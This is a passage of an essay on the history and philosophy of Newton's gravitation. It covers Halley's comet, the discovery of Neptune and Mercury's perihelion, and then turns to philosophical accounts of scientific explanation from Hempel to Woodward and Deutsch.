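Newton derived his law from Kepler's area law and from orbits that stay fixed, but if his law is true, neither is exactly right. The French physicist Pierre Duhem later pressed the puzzle of how a law can be deduced from premises it contradicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton needed the premises to be only nearly true, since he had shown that a nearly fixed orbit implies a nearly inverse-square force. He then took the law as exact and worked out that the premises would also be exact if the Sun stayed at rest and the planets did not act on each other.

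Because of this, astronomers could learn more from errors than before. When a fitted curve misses an observation by a few arcminutes, they learn only that the curve is imperfect. But if Newton's law is right, a planet leaves its ellipse only because some other force is acting on it, and astronomers can look for the source. Newton attributed the irregularities of Jupiter and Saturn, which had puzzled Kepler, to the two planets' mutual attraction.

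### Cannonballs and a shrinking Sun

Newton asked what would happen if someone threw a stone from a mountain faster and faster. It would land farther and farther away until it went right round the Earth without hitting the ground, or flew off into space. His law of gravitation gives the speeds needed. Near the ground, ignoring the air, a circular orbit requires v²/r = g, where r is the Earth's radius and g is 9.81 m/s². That makes v about 7.9 km/s, and 11.2 km/s is enough to escape. Kepler's laws cannot give these speeds because they contain no masses. In 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik went into orbit at roughly the speed Newton's law requires.

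The theory also shows that the effect of a change can depend on how quickly it happens. A planet on a circular orbit would escape if the Sun lost half its mass overnight. If the Sun lost the same mass gradually, over millions of years, the pull would always point at the Sun, so the planet would keep sweeping out area at the same rate, and r × v would stay constant. On a circular orbit v² = GM/r, so M × r would also stay constant. Once the Sun had lost half its mass, the Earth would be twice as far away and moving half as fast, and its year would be four times as long.

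### What Newton still had to fit

Newton's theory needs seven numbers per planet, one more than Kepler's. A Keplerian orbit takes six: its size, its shape, three angles of orientation and the planet's position on some date. Newton's theory takes three for the planet's starting position, three for its velocity and one for its mass. But the mass applies to many different observations. Jupiter's mass, measured from its moons, also determines how much Jupiter disturbs Saturn, how far it moves the Sun and how it bends the path of a passing comet.

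The power of 2 also came from data. Newton inferred it from the planets' periods and nearly fixed orbits, so they are weak evidence that the theory can predict. The Moon's acceleration and the comets are much stronger evidence, because Newton already had the law when he applied it to them.

The *Principia* also contains some curve fitting. Newton wanted to show that no fluid fills the heavens, so he had to know how fluids resist moving bodies. He assumed that the resistance was a sum of terms, each depending on a different power of speed, and tried to find them from how pendulums slow down, but no such formula fitted his data. He then timed globes falling through water and from the dome of St Paul's Cathedral, and the results agreed well with his formula for the main term, which came from the fluid's inertia. But in 1752 Jean le Rond d'Alembert showed that a fluid with no internal friction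 would not resist a moving body at all, so resistance cannot be split up as Newton had assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Newton's result "merely a curve-fit". Newton had used much the same method as he did for gravity, and he could not tell from the good agreement that this time it had failed.

### Attraction without a mechanism

Many of Newton's ablest readers accepted his calculations but denied that he had explained anything. At the time, most natural philosophers followed some version of the mechanical philosophy, in which bodies affect each other only by contact. René Descartes had therefore proposed that whirlpools of invisible fluid, called *vortices*, carry the planets around the Sun. A French review of 1688 praised the *Principia* as a perfect work of mechanics and said Newton now only had to supply "a Physics as exact as his Mechanics".

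Huygens conceded more to Newton than most. Newton's argument from comets, some of which travel against the direction of the planets, convinced him that Descartes's vortices did not exist. He also accepted that an inverse-square force draws the planets towards the Sun. But he would not accept that every particle attracts every other, because he could see no mechanical cause for it. He wrote that the principle of attraction "seems to me absurd", and wondered why Newton had based so many difficult calculations on it.

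Part of this disagreement could be tested. The Earth's spin makes it bulge at the equator. Huygens calculated that it should be flattened by about 1 part in 578, while Newton, who included the attraction between the Earth's own particles, got 1 part in 230. Clocks carried on a sea voyage at first seemed to support Huygens, but expeditions to Lapland and Peru in the 1730s and 1740s decided the matter in Newton's favour. The modern value is 1 in 298, lower than Newton's mainly because he assumed the Earth is equally dense throughout, when its core is much denser.

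The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his own vortex theory in 1689. It produced elliptical orbits, equal areas and an inverse-square attraction. He said he had found it independently, but his manuscripts show that he worked it out after studying the *Principia* closely. He accused Newton of bringing back the "occult qualities" of medieval philosophy, hidden powers that name an effect without explaining it. His better argument was that a vortex explains why the planets all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's law allows them to orbit in any direction, and he attributed the arrangement to God. Astronomers now explain it by the rotating disc of gas and dust from which the planets formed. The gap Leibniz found was real, but it was in the planets' starting positions and velocities, which Newton took from observation, not in the law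 of gravity.

Newton answered his critics in an essay at the end of the second edition, in 1713. He wrote that he had been unable to find the cause of gravity from the phenomena, and "I do not feign hypotheses". He thought it "enough that gravity should really exist" and act by the laws he had given, which account for the motions of the heavens and the sea. He answered the charge of occult qualities by saying that his principles were plain to see and only their causes were hidden.

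In the preface to the same edition, Cotes argued that a cause is occult if nobody has shown that it exists, and that this was true of the vortices, whereas observation had established gravity. He also argued that a chain of causes, such as the one that traces a clock's motion to its weight, must end in a simplest cause that nothing simpler can explain. Someone who rejects gravity for lacking a further cause would therefore have to reject every simplest cause, and all of physics with it.

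Cotes's second argument shows that some causes must go unexplained, but not that gravity is one of them, and Newton doubted that it was. In 1693 he wrote to the theologian Richard Bentley that the idea of one body acting on another through empty space, with nothing to carry the force, was "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. He agreed with Huygens and Leibniz that an explanation of gravity was missing, but did not think anyone had to find it before relying on the law. The evidence supported him on this point, because the vortex theories had a mechanism but could not account for the comets.

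### An intelligible world or intelligible theories

In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), the linguist Noam Chomsky argues that Newton's admission changed the aims of science. Galileo and his successors had wanted to understand the world as one understands a clock, and they counted a phenomenon as intelligible if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that produced it. Newton showed that the world is not such a machine. Over the following generations, Chomsky argues, scientists stopped expecting the world itself to be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories.

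Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, writes that "Newton exorcised the machine, leaving the ghost intact", the ghost being the immaterial mind. This reverses the common account, in which Newton proved that the world is a machine and so left no place for such a mind. Chomsky cites David Hume, who praised Newton for showing the limits of the mechanical philosophy and so returning nature's ultimate secrets to obscurity.

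The writings of Huygens, Leibniz and Newton support this well as history, but it is less clear how much understanding scientists gave up. Chomsky himself quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought that a world of billiard balls would seem intelligible only because it would never surprise us enough to show that we did not understand it. If Russell was right, pushing is more familiar than pulling but no easier to understand. Readers could picture the vortices, but they could not use them to calculate how fast to throw a stone to put it into orbit.

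The critics were nevertheless right to distrust a force that crosses empty space instantly. Under Newton's law, if something knocked the Sun sideways, the Earth's path would begin to change at the same moment. According to Einstein's theory of 1915, changes in gravity travel at the speed of light, so the Earth would stay on its old path for about eight minutes.

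## What Newton's theory predicted beyond its data, 1758 to 1915

Readers who disliked a force without a mechanism could still test its predictions. Between 1758 and 1915, astronomers applied Newton's law to three cases he had not used to find it: a comet's return, an unseen planet and a slow turning of Mercury's orbit. The law succeeded in the first two cases but failed for Mercury.

### Halley's comet

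Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path, and concluded that they were one comet. It had returned after about 76 years the first time and 75 the second. Charles Messier (1765), in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet*, describes how Halley used Newton's theory to account for such differences. The comet had spent several months near Jupiter in 1681, and Jupiter's pull must have changed its speed and therefore how long its next orbit would take. Halley, who died in 1742, expected it back at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759, but did not attempt an exact calculation.

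Clairaut did the calculation with the astronomer Joseph Lalande and the mathematician Nicole-Reine Lepaute. No simple formula gives the motion of three bodies that all attract one another, so the team traced the positions of the Sun, Jupiter and the comet through the whole orbit, as History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley's Comet* explains. At each stage they calculated the strength and direction of the planets' pull on the comet and how much it changed the orbit. After six months they concluded that Jupiter would delay the comet by 518 days and Saturn by 100, making this circuit 618 days longer than the last. In November 1758 Clairaut forecast that the comet would reach *perihelion*, its closest point to the Sun, in the middle of April 1759. He warned that the small quantities he had neglected could change the date by a month. Whewell later remarked that they had worked in haste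 so that the result "might appear as a prediction".

They finished just in time. Observers first saw the comet on Christmas night, according to *Edmond Halley Successfully Predicts the Return of the Great Comet of 1682*, and it reached perihelion on 13 March.

A theory of perturbations was needed only to predict how much the comet's orbit would differ in length from the previous one. If the two had taken equal time, the comet would have arrived in early August 1757. It came about 586 days later. Clairaut's team had calculated a delay of 618 days, so their error of one month in 76 years was an error of about 5% in the delay.

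Someone looking only for patterns could have noticed that the circuits alternated between 76 and 75 years, and forecast September 1758, which would have been wrong by only six months. But the alternation was an accident. If the pattern had held, the following circuit would have been short, but it lasted 76.7 years, until November 1835.

The comet also tested the law at new distances. Myrvold and Harper point out that the known planets covered only six narrow ranges of distance from the Sun, and that a formula fitted to those ranges could give any value between or beyond them. Halley's comet travels from 0.58 to about 35 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and its farthest point is nearly four times as far out as Saturn.

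### Neptune

Uranus, which Herschel discovered in 1781, strayed from its calculated orbit. Earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times, starting in 1690, but had mistaken it for a star. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović 2016) recounts that no single orbit fitted both the old and the new observations, even after astronomers had allowed for the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. George Smith's *Closing the Loop* reports that the error in its calculated position had reached 2 arcminutes by the mid-1840s.

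Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables for Uranus, blamed the discrepancies on the old observations. Others suggested that a comet had hit the planet, that it had a massive moon, that some medium was slowing it down, or that gravity followed a different law so far from the Sun. Bad old observations could not explain why the tables soon disagreed with new observations too, and a single collision could not explain why the errors kept changing. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, looked for an unseen planet.

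A planet beyond Uranus moves more slowly, so Uranus catches up and passes it. The unseen planet's gravity pulls Uranus forward before the pass and backward afterwards. Astronomers can therefore use the errors in Uranus's predicted position to work out when the two planets were in line, about 1822, and so in which direction the unseen planet lay at that time.

The distance is much harder to find, because a heavy planet far away and a lighter one nearby can have almost the same effect. Le Verrier took his starting value from the Titius–Bode rule, which gives the distances of the planets, with the Earth's as the unit, as

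0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus and 6 for Uranus. For n = 7 the rule gives 38.8. It had no theory behind it and was a pure curve fit, although it had worked for Uranus.

At the end of August 1846 Le Verrier predicted that the planet would be at longitude 325°58′, as seen from the Sun. He wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, and Galle searched on the night the letter arrived, 23 September. Galle read out the positions of stars while the student Heinrich d'Arrest checked them against a new chart, until they found one that was not on the chart. It was at 326°57′, about a degree from the prediction, and by the next night it had moved.

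John Couch Adams, in Cambridge, had worked on the same problem, but *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) notes that he published his orbit only after the discovery. A note he supposedly wrote in 1845 places the planet within 2° of its true position. Krajnović doubts the date and adds that Adams's predictions ranged over more than 20°.

Both men got the orbit wrong:

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
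|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period in years | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass, in millionths of the Sun's | 110 | 150 | 52 |

Le Verrier's orbit was nearly right for the decades that mattered, although the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce concluded that Galle had found Neptune by "a happy accident". The orbit was so off-centre that his planet came within 32 or 33 astronomical units of the Sun around the time Uranus passed it. His planet moved 1.66° a year on average but about 2.07° when closest to the Sun, compared with 2.18° for Neptune. Over the 24 years from 1822 to the discovery, the difference between those last two rates adds up to less than 3°. He had also made his planet twice as heavy as Neptune, which partly made up for its extra distance.

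This was partly luck, since the observations fell on both sides of the date when the planets were in line. Peirce changed his mind, though, after astronomers used the moon Triton to measure Neptune's mass. He calculated that the real Neptune accounted for Uranus's motion, including the observation of 1690, which had fitted both predictions worst. The Titius–Bode rule had caused the error in the calculation, and Newton's law accounted for Uranus's motion better with the real planet than with the one Le Verrier had predicted.

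### Adding an epicycle and adding a planet

An astronomer could have matched Uranus's departures from its predicted path by adding a small circle to the path, but the circle would have implied nothing about any other body. An unseen planet had to be somewhere in the sky, where astronomers could look for it with a telescope. It also had to pull on bodies other than Uranus, and astronomers later found the small disturbances that Neptune causes in Saturn's motion.

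Smith argues that this was how astronomers really tested Newton's theory. Their calculations almost never agreed completely with observation. The only period without a recognised discrepancy ran from 1788, when Laplace seemed to have explained the last of them, until Uranus departed from its predicted path about three decades later. The test was whether astronomers could find a physical cause for each remaining error. Smith requires the cause to be *robust*, meaning that it has other effects that astronomers can check. They then included it in the next calculation, which usually revealed a smaller error. They could not have detected the 2′ error of Uranus, for instance, without first subtracting the larger effects of Jupiter and Saturn. Finding the cause of each new error therefore also supported the earlier corrections.

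Often the cause was something astronomers already knew about. Jupiter passes Saturn about every 20 years, and because both orbits are off-centre, their pulls on each other before and after passing do not fully cancel. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace used only the planets' masses, periods and orbits to show that the leftover effect builds up in one direction for some 450 years and then reverses. At its peak it displaces Saturn by 60′, twice the apparent width of the Moon.

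A force other than gravity can also make a forecast wrong. Halley's comet returned in 1910 about three days later than the best forecast. Jets of gas from the comet push it slightly off course, and astronomers now allow for such forces, as *Halley's Comet Over New Zealand In 1910* (2026) notes.

One term in the theory of the Moon's motion began as a curve fit and was later explained. In 1919 Ernest Brown published a theory with over 1,400 terms derived from gravity and one added only to match the observations. Twenty years later Harold Spencer Jones found the same fluctuation in the motions of Mercury and the Sun, but smaller in proportion to their slower movement across the sky. An unsteady clock would have exactly this effect, and astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock. Atomic clocks have since confirmed that the Earth does not turn at a perfectly steady rate.

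### Mercury and Vulcan

Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion moves forward. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated how much of this advance the other planets cause. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* lists his results in arcseconds per century: 280.6 from Venus, 152.6 from Jupiter, 83.6 from the Earth and 9.9 from the rest, or 526.7 in all. The observed advance was 38 arcseconds per century greater. In 1882 Simon Newcomb, of the US Naval Observatory, revised the difference to 43 arcseconds, which is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit.

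Le Verrier proposed a planet, or a belt of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. The same year an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, announced that he had seen such a planet, and the press called it Vulcan. Other people reported sightings, and astronomers travelled to the solar eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 partly to look for it, according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014). Nobody found credible evidence of it. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a body with the proposed mass, 1/17 of Mercury's, could not produce the extra 43″. It would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and would then have been visible since antiquity.

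Newcomb examined and rejected several other causes. A slightly flattened Sun could have turned the orbit, for example, but measurements of the Sun's disc showed that it was not flattened enough. He still had to produce accurate tables, so he adopted a correction equivalent to the astronomer Asaph Hall's suggestion that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. By Newton's formula for turning orbits, this turns Mercury's orbit by an extra 0.104″ on each of its 415 laps in a century, or 43″ in all.

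Changing the power of distance in Newton's law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit was curve fitting, and it failed for the Moon. By 1903 Brown had shown that the Moon's motion allowed a change of at most 0.00000004, a quarter of what Mercury required.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing 43″ from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. In this theory an orbit turns on each lap by an extra angle of

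6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the planet's average distance and e is its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035″ per lap, or 43.0″ a century. Astronomers and physicists had measured all these quantities for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing left to adjust. Smith gives figures for the inner planets, in arcseconds per century:

| Planet | Leftover, modern measurements | Newcomb's correction | General relativity |
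|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.1 | 43.37 | 42.98 |
| Venus | 8.65 | 16.98 | 8.61 |
| Earth | 3.85 | 10.45 | 3.84 |
| Mars | 1.36 | 5.55 | 1.35 |

Newcomb's correction matches Mercury, the planet he fitted it to, but is roughly two to four times too large for the others. Einstein knew about Mercury's 43″ while he was working on his theory, and in 1913 he had used it to check an earlier version, which gave only 18″. The 43″ was therefore not strictly unseen data, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. The figures for the other planets are cleaner evidence, since astronomers did not clearly detect the effect for Venus until the 1950s.

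### Did Newtonians patch their theory too?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that the law of gravitation does not predict any orbit by itself. *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective* (Soudin, 2025) quotes his example. To calculate the Earth's orbit from the law, one might assume that only the Sun and the Earth exist, that they are in a hard vacuum, and that no other forces act on them. Putnam called these assumptions *auxiliary statements*. When a prediction fails, scientists usually change the auxiliary statements before they question the theory. With Uranus, astronomers first assumed that they knew all the planets, then that there was exactly one more.

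Putnam was criticising Karl Popper's view that scientists test a theory by trying to refute it, and did not fault the astronomers. But one can use his point to object that if Newtonians could add a planet whenever a prediction failed, they were protecting their theory much as astronomers could have protected Ptolemy's by adding circles.

Smith's requirement of a robust cause answers most of this objection. Newtonians could propose any planet, but they then had to find it, and they never found Vulcan. Newton had followed a similar rule. When he could explain only half of the movement of the Moon's orbit, he wondered whether the Earth's magnetism caused the rest, but he left the strength of the magnetic force as an unknown instead of setting it to whatever value would fit the observations.

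The objection is right that no rule told astronomers when to stop looking. They kept Newton's theory for the 56 years that Mercury's leftover error remained unexplained. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Smith quotes, wrote that no single disagreement between theory and experiment "stands up and waves a flag" to show that it is important. In 1895 Newcomb listed four unexplained discrepancies among the inner planets. One of them, in the orbit of Venus, disappeared when another astronomer redid the work in the 1950s. It was sensible to keep a theory that had explained so much, at least until someone had a better one.

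### What survived

Newton's theory is false, although it had passed tests as severe as predicting the comet's return and Neptune's position. According to general relativity, a planet moves freely through curved space and time, and no force pulls it towards the Sun. Newton also wrongly assumed that if two distant events happen at the same moment for one observer, they do so for every observer.

Yet the calculations barely changed. Einstein required his theory to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and steady and bodies move slowly compared with light. For Mercury, relativity changes the Sun's pull by only about one part in ten million. Einstein's success also depended on Newton's law, which astronomers had used to calculate the other planets' effects on Mercury. The 43″ is what remains after subtracting those effects. Myrvold and Harper note that modern planetary tables still include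 the attractions among the Sun, Moon and planets, with corrections from relativity.

Smith thinks the most durable knowledge from those two centuries is the list of things that make a difference to the planets' motions. In Einstein's theory, as in Newton's, Neptune disturbs Uranus, and the off-centre orbits of Jupiter and Saturn cause their 900-year cycle. Many of the Newtonian answers about what would happen under different conditions also survived. For example, the cycle would almost vanish in both theories if the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn were circles around the same centre.

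The evidence had always been stronger for some parts of the theory than for others. Stan and Smeenk write in *Theory, Evidence, Data* that there was ample evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but only weak evidence that it depends on the masses of both bodies. Astronomers had calculated the planets' masses from their pulls, so they could not use those pulls to show that pull is proportional to mass. Physicists had to test that in a laboratory, where they could vary the masses.

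The tests were also all confined to the solar system, where gravity is unusually weak and nearly constant, and nobody at the time could have recognised this as a limitation. Halley's comet tested the theory at a new distance from the Sun and on a new shape of orbit, but still in weak gravity. Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun, moves through the strongest gravity of any planet, and its orbit was the first to reveal the theory's error.

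## Philosophers on prediction, explanation and understanding since 1948

Mercury's orbit showed that Newton's theory was false, but few people would conclude that Newton had explained nothing. Since 1948, philosophers have tried to work out what an explanation is and what a person must grasp to understand something, often using examples from astronomy. One way to compare their accounts is to apply each to one of the oldest puzzles in astronomy, why Mars appears to reverse direction when it is opposite the Sun.

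### Three answers about Mars

Ptolemy explains Mars's backward motion at opposition by placing the planet on the inner side of its epicycle, while Copernicus explains it by the Earth overtaking Mars. Copernicus's explanation requires the Earth to cover more distance per second than Mars, as well as complete its orbit sooner. At opposition the two planets move in the same direction, the Earth at 29.8 km/s and Mars at 24.1 km/s, so Mars moves backward relative to the Earth at 5.7 km/s.

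Copernicus had to take these speeds from observation, whereas Newton could derive the difference between them. If the Sun's pull weakens as distance to the power n, a planet on a circular orbit of radius r has a speed v given by

v² ∝ 1/rⁿ⁻¹

With n = 2, planets nearer the Sun move faster. With n = 1 they would all move equally fast, and Mars would pause at opposition without turning back. If n were less than 1, Mars would not even pause.

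The puzzle contains two questions. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that anyone who asks why something happened has an alternative in mind. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than bakeries, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything. Ptolemy could likewise explain why Mars turns back instead of carrying on eastward, but not why it does so at opposition instead of a month later, because he had set the timing of the epicycle to match his observations.

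Van Fraassen puts no limit on what may count as relevant to a question. Kitcher objects that any truth could then explain any other, given a suitably chosen question. Most of the other accounts are attempts to find such a limit.

### Explaining as deriving from laws

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances. The description of the event must follow logically from these premises, and the derivation must need the laws. The premises must also be testable and true. Philosophers call this the *deductive-nomological model*; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deriving the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the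 Sun, and their present positions and velocities.

On this view, explanation and prediction are the same argument used at different times. The derivation explains why Mars turned back if astronomers already know that it did, and predicts it if they don't know yet. Hempel later connected such derivations with understanding because they show that the event "was to be expected". But he treated understanding itself as psychological. According to Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, he thought that whether people understand an event through an explanation depends on their beliefs and abilities.

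For Hempel and Oppenheim, a fundamental law cannot mention particular objects, and a rule that does mention one is a law only if it follows from fundamental laws. Ptolemy could derive the backward motion of Mars years ahead, but not from laws in this sense. His rule that the epicycle of Mars turns once a year does not follow from anything more general, and neither do Copernicus's orbits.

The condition that the premises be true causes more trouble, because it also excludes Newton. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the premises be well confirmed. An account could then be a correct explanation in one century and stop being one in the next, so they preferred to say that a refuted account had never been an explanation. By that standard, Newton never explained why Mars turns back. Yet in the same paper, 33 years after general relativity, they gave the derivation of Galileo's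 law of falling bodies from Newton's laws as a model explanation. Even that derivation is inexact, because Galileo's law gives a falling stone a constant acceleration, whereas Newton's laws imply that it grows by about 3 parts in 10 million for every metre the stone falls.

Hempel and Oppenheim also had a looser category, the *potential explanation*, whose premises need not be true. It includes Newton's account of Mars and most other explanations in the history of science.

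### Flagpoles, barometers and Babylonians

When the Sun is 45° above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. Anyone who knows that light travels in straight lines can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, and this seems to explain the shadow. But one can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, and that derivation fits the model just as well without explaining why the pole is 10 metres high. Similarly, Copernicus could calculate the size of Mars's orbit relative to the Earth's from the size of Mars's loops, but the loops don't explain why the orbit is that size.

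Wesley Salmon, who credits the flagpole example to Sylvain Bromberger, collected the standard counterexamples in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. A sharp fall in a barometer reliably precedes a storm, so we can predict the storm from the reading. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Two of the other examples are astronomical. We can derive a lunar eclipse from the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon a week afterwards as easily as from their positions a week before, but hardly anyone would call the derivation from the later positions an explanation. Long before Newton, sailors could derive high water from the position and phase of the Moon, but they had no explanation of it until Newton.

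The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made a similar argument from history in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). The Babylonians could forecast eclipses and the movements of the planets by arithmetic, but in Toulmin's view they did not understand these events. They also tried to forecast earthquakes and plagues of locusts by similar methods, and could not see why the arithmetic worked for astronomical events but failed for earthquakes and locusts. The early Greek philosophers of Ionia had many ideas about what the heavenly bodies were but almost no ability to forecast their behaviour. Toulmin concluded that forecasting is an application of science and not its central aim.

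A defender of Hempel could reply that the Babylonian rules were not laws. The rule that Mars returns after 79 years depends on the periods the planets happen to have, and it would fail in another solar system. This reply seems correct, and it preserves Hempel's definition of explanation. But it also means that people can predict reliably without being able to explain, so the defender has to give up half of the symmetry between explanation and prediction.

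The other half, that every explanation could have served as a prediction, also has a counterexample, which Kitcher takes from Michael Scriven. A mayor develops paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. His syphilis explains it, but few untreated patients develop paresis, so no doctor would have predicted it. Planetary astronomy offers no such cases, because its laws leave little to chance. Someone who knew only the history of planetary astronomy could easily come to believe that explanations always predict.

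### Fewer assumptions

Hempel and Oppenheim could not specify why some derivations of a law explain it and others do not. Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, but they also follow from the single statement that Kepler's laws and Boyle's law of gases are both true. Only the first derivation explains Kepler's laws. Hempel and Oppenheim thought this was because Newton's laws are more comprehensive, but they had no criterion for comprehensiveness and left the problem open in a footnote.

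In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) began with explanations of this kind, in which one regularity accounts for another. He used the barometer to argue that having grounds to expect something is different from understanding it. He also rejected the popular idea that scientists explain the unfamiliar by relating it to the familiar. Most of us are familiar with refrigerators but don't understand them, and physicists explain the familiar reflection of light with unfamiliar electromagnetic waves. The facts used in an explanation need not be understood themselves. A law of physics may be a brute fact and still explain other things, which would answer Leibniz's complaint that gravity was an occult quality.

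In Friedman's view, science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent assumptions that scientists have to accept. Newton did this when he replaced separate laws for the planets, the Moon and falling stones with one set of laws. Joining Kepler's laws to Boyle's law with the word "and" does not reduce the number of assumptions.

But it is hard to count a theory's assumptions. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories make equally many if we count adjustable numbers, but Copernicus's makes fewer if we count unexplained links between the planets and the Sun. Counting adjustable numbers would even make Newton's theory less unified than Kepler's, because Newton's adds a mass for each planet.

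Friedman's solution was to count two claims separately if scientists could have grounds for accepting one that were not also grounds for accepting the other. Salmon later pointed out that even Newton's law of gravitation is not a single claim by this test. It can be divided into a law for pairs of heavenly bodies, a law for a heavenly body and a small object, and a law for pairs of small objects. The evidence for these came respectively from the planets, from falling bodies, and from Henry Cavendish's 1798 measurement of the attraction between lead balls.

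Kitcher therefore counted patterns of argument instead of assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that scientists explain by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible, and that a pattern is better the more tightly it restricts the arguments that can fit it. This gives him a reason to deny that a flagpole's shadow explains its height. We can derive the size of nearly any object, including a flagpole, from how it came into being and what has happened to it since. A second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, and it could not replace the first because many objects cast no usable shadow.

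Ptolemy does fairly well by this measure, since he used nearly the same pattern for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and Venus. But his pattern allows an epicycle with any period. Copernicus's pattern is stricter, because the argument for every planet has to use the same orbit of the Earth. Newton's pattern also covers comets, moons and tides.

Kitcher also hoped to derive the difference between cause and effect from unification alone, but the planets are a problem for this view. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. The philosopher Eric Barnes argued in 1992 that astronomers can derive the planets' present positions from their future ones by a pattern exactly as unified as the usual derivation from their past ones. Kitcher could have accepted that neither direction is more explanatory in fundamental physics, but he did not want to. It seems that unification accounts for much of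 what Copernicus and Newton achieved, but not for the direction of an explanation.

### Causes and interventions

In Salmon's 1984 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, to explain an event is to trace the causal processes that led to it and the points where they met and changed one another. A *causal process* is one that can carry a mark. A baseball is a causal process because a scuff on its surface stays there as the ball flies. A moving shadow isn't, because a distortion made at one place on its edge doesn't travel with it.

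The backward drift of Mars across the stars is like the motion of a shadow, because nothing travels along that path. Only the direction of the line from the Earth to Mars changes. Copernicus attributed the drift to the motions of these two bodies, each of which could carry a mark. This was a real advance by Salmon's standard, although Copernicus had no account of what moves them. Ptolemy's epicycle would meet that standard only if the solid shells he later described had existed.

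Newton's theory creates a problem for Salmon's account. Salmon's processes interact where they meet, as billiard balls do, but in Newton's theory the Sun pulls Mars across empty space and nothing passes between them. Taken literally, Salmon's account implies that Newtonian gravity explains nothing. Many philosophers have been reluctant to accept this conclusion, though Huygens and Leibniz would have accepted it. Einstein's theory might satisfy Salmon's account, because in Einstein's theory changes in gravity spread continuously through space.

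The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock raised a further difficulty. Even with billiard balls, tracing a process does not show which of its properties make a difference to the outcome. A cue ball carries a spot of chalk as well as its momentum, but only the momentum affects where the next ball goes. Mars similarly carries its red colour round its orbit, though the colour has no effect on the orbit. Salmon conceded Hitchcock's point in 1997.

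In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward bases explanation on what makes a difference to an outcome. In his account, an explanation correctly answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. These differences are produced by *interventions*, which alter one thing and affect the outcome only through it. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip leaves the pole unchanged. Similarly, pushing the barometer's needle down does not bring on a storm.

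Suppose something made the Sun take 400 days to go round the zodiac instead of 365. In Ptolemy's system, the epicycle of Mars has its own period, so Mars would still loop every 780 days, while oppositions would come every 957 days. Starting from a loop at opposition, the second loop after it would come about a year before the second opposition. In Copernicus's system, the Sun would appear to slow down only if the Earth did, and Mars would still turn back at opposition. Only Newton's law covers changes to the Sun's mass. If the Sun had half its mass and the planets circled it at their present distances, every orbit would take √2 times as long, and Mars would still turn back at opposition, every 1,103 days.

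This account does not require a mechanism, so a theory can explain even if it involves action at a distance. Nor does anyone have to be able to carry out the intervention. On this account, Newton's theory explains the tides because it implies how they would change if the Moon were twice as far away. The relationship need not be a universal law either, as long as it continues to hold under some range of changes.

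Astronomers have trouble getting evidence because they cannot slow down the Earth to see what happens. They have to rely on differences that already exist, such as the moons of Jupiter, which circle a much lighter body than the Sun. Someone with Huygens's worries could also object that Woodward leaves out how the Sun's pull reaches Mars. But Woodward can treat that as a separate question and say that Newton explained the orbits but not gravity, much as Newton himself did.

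### Hard to vary, and gears

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a related test in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that it would no longer account for the facts if its details were changed. Deutsch's example of a bad explanation is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is grieving for her daughter. Other gods with other motives would explain winter equally well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could have adjusted the story, whereas the tilt of the Earth's axis already implies opposite seasons in the two hemispheres.

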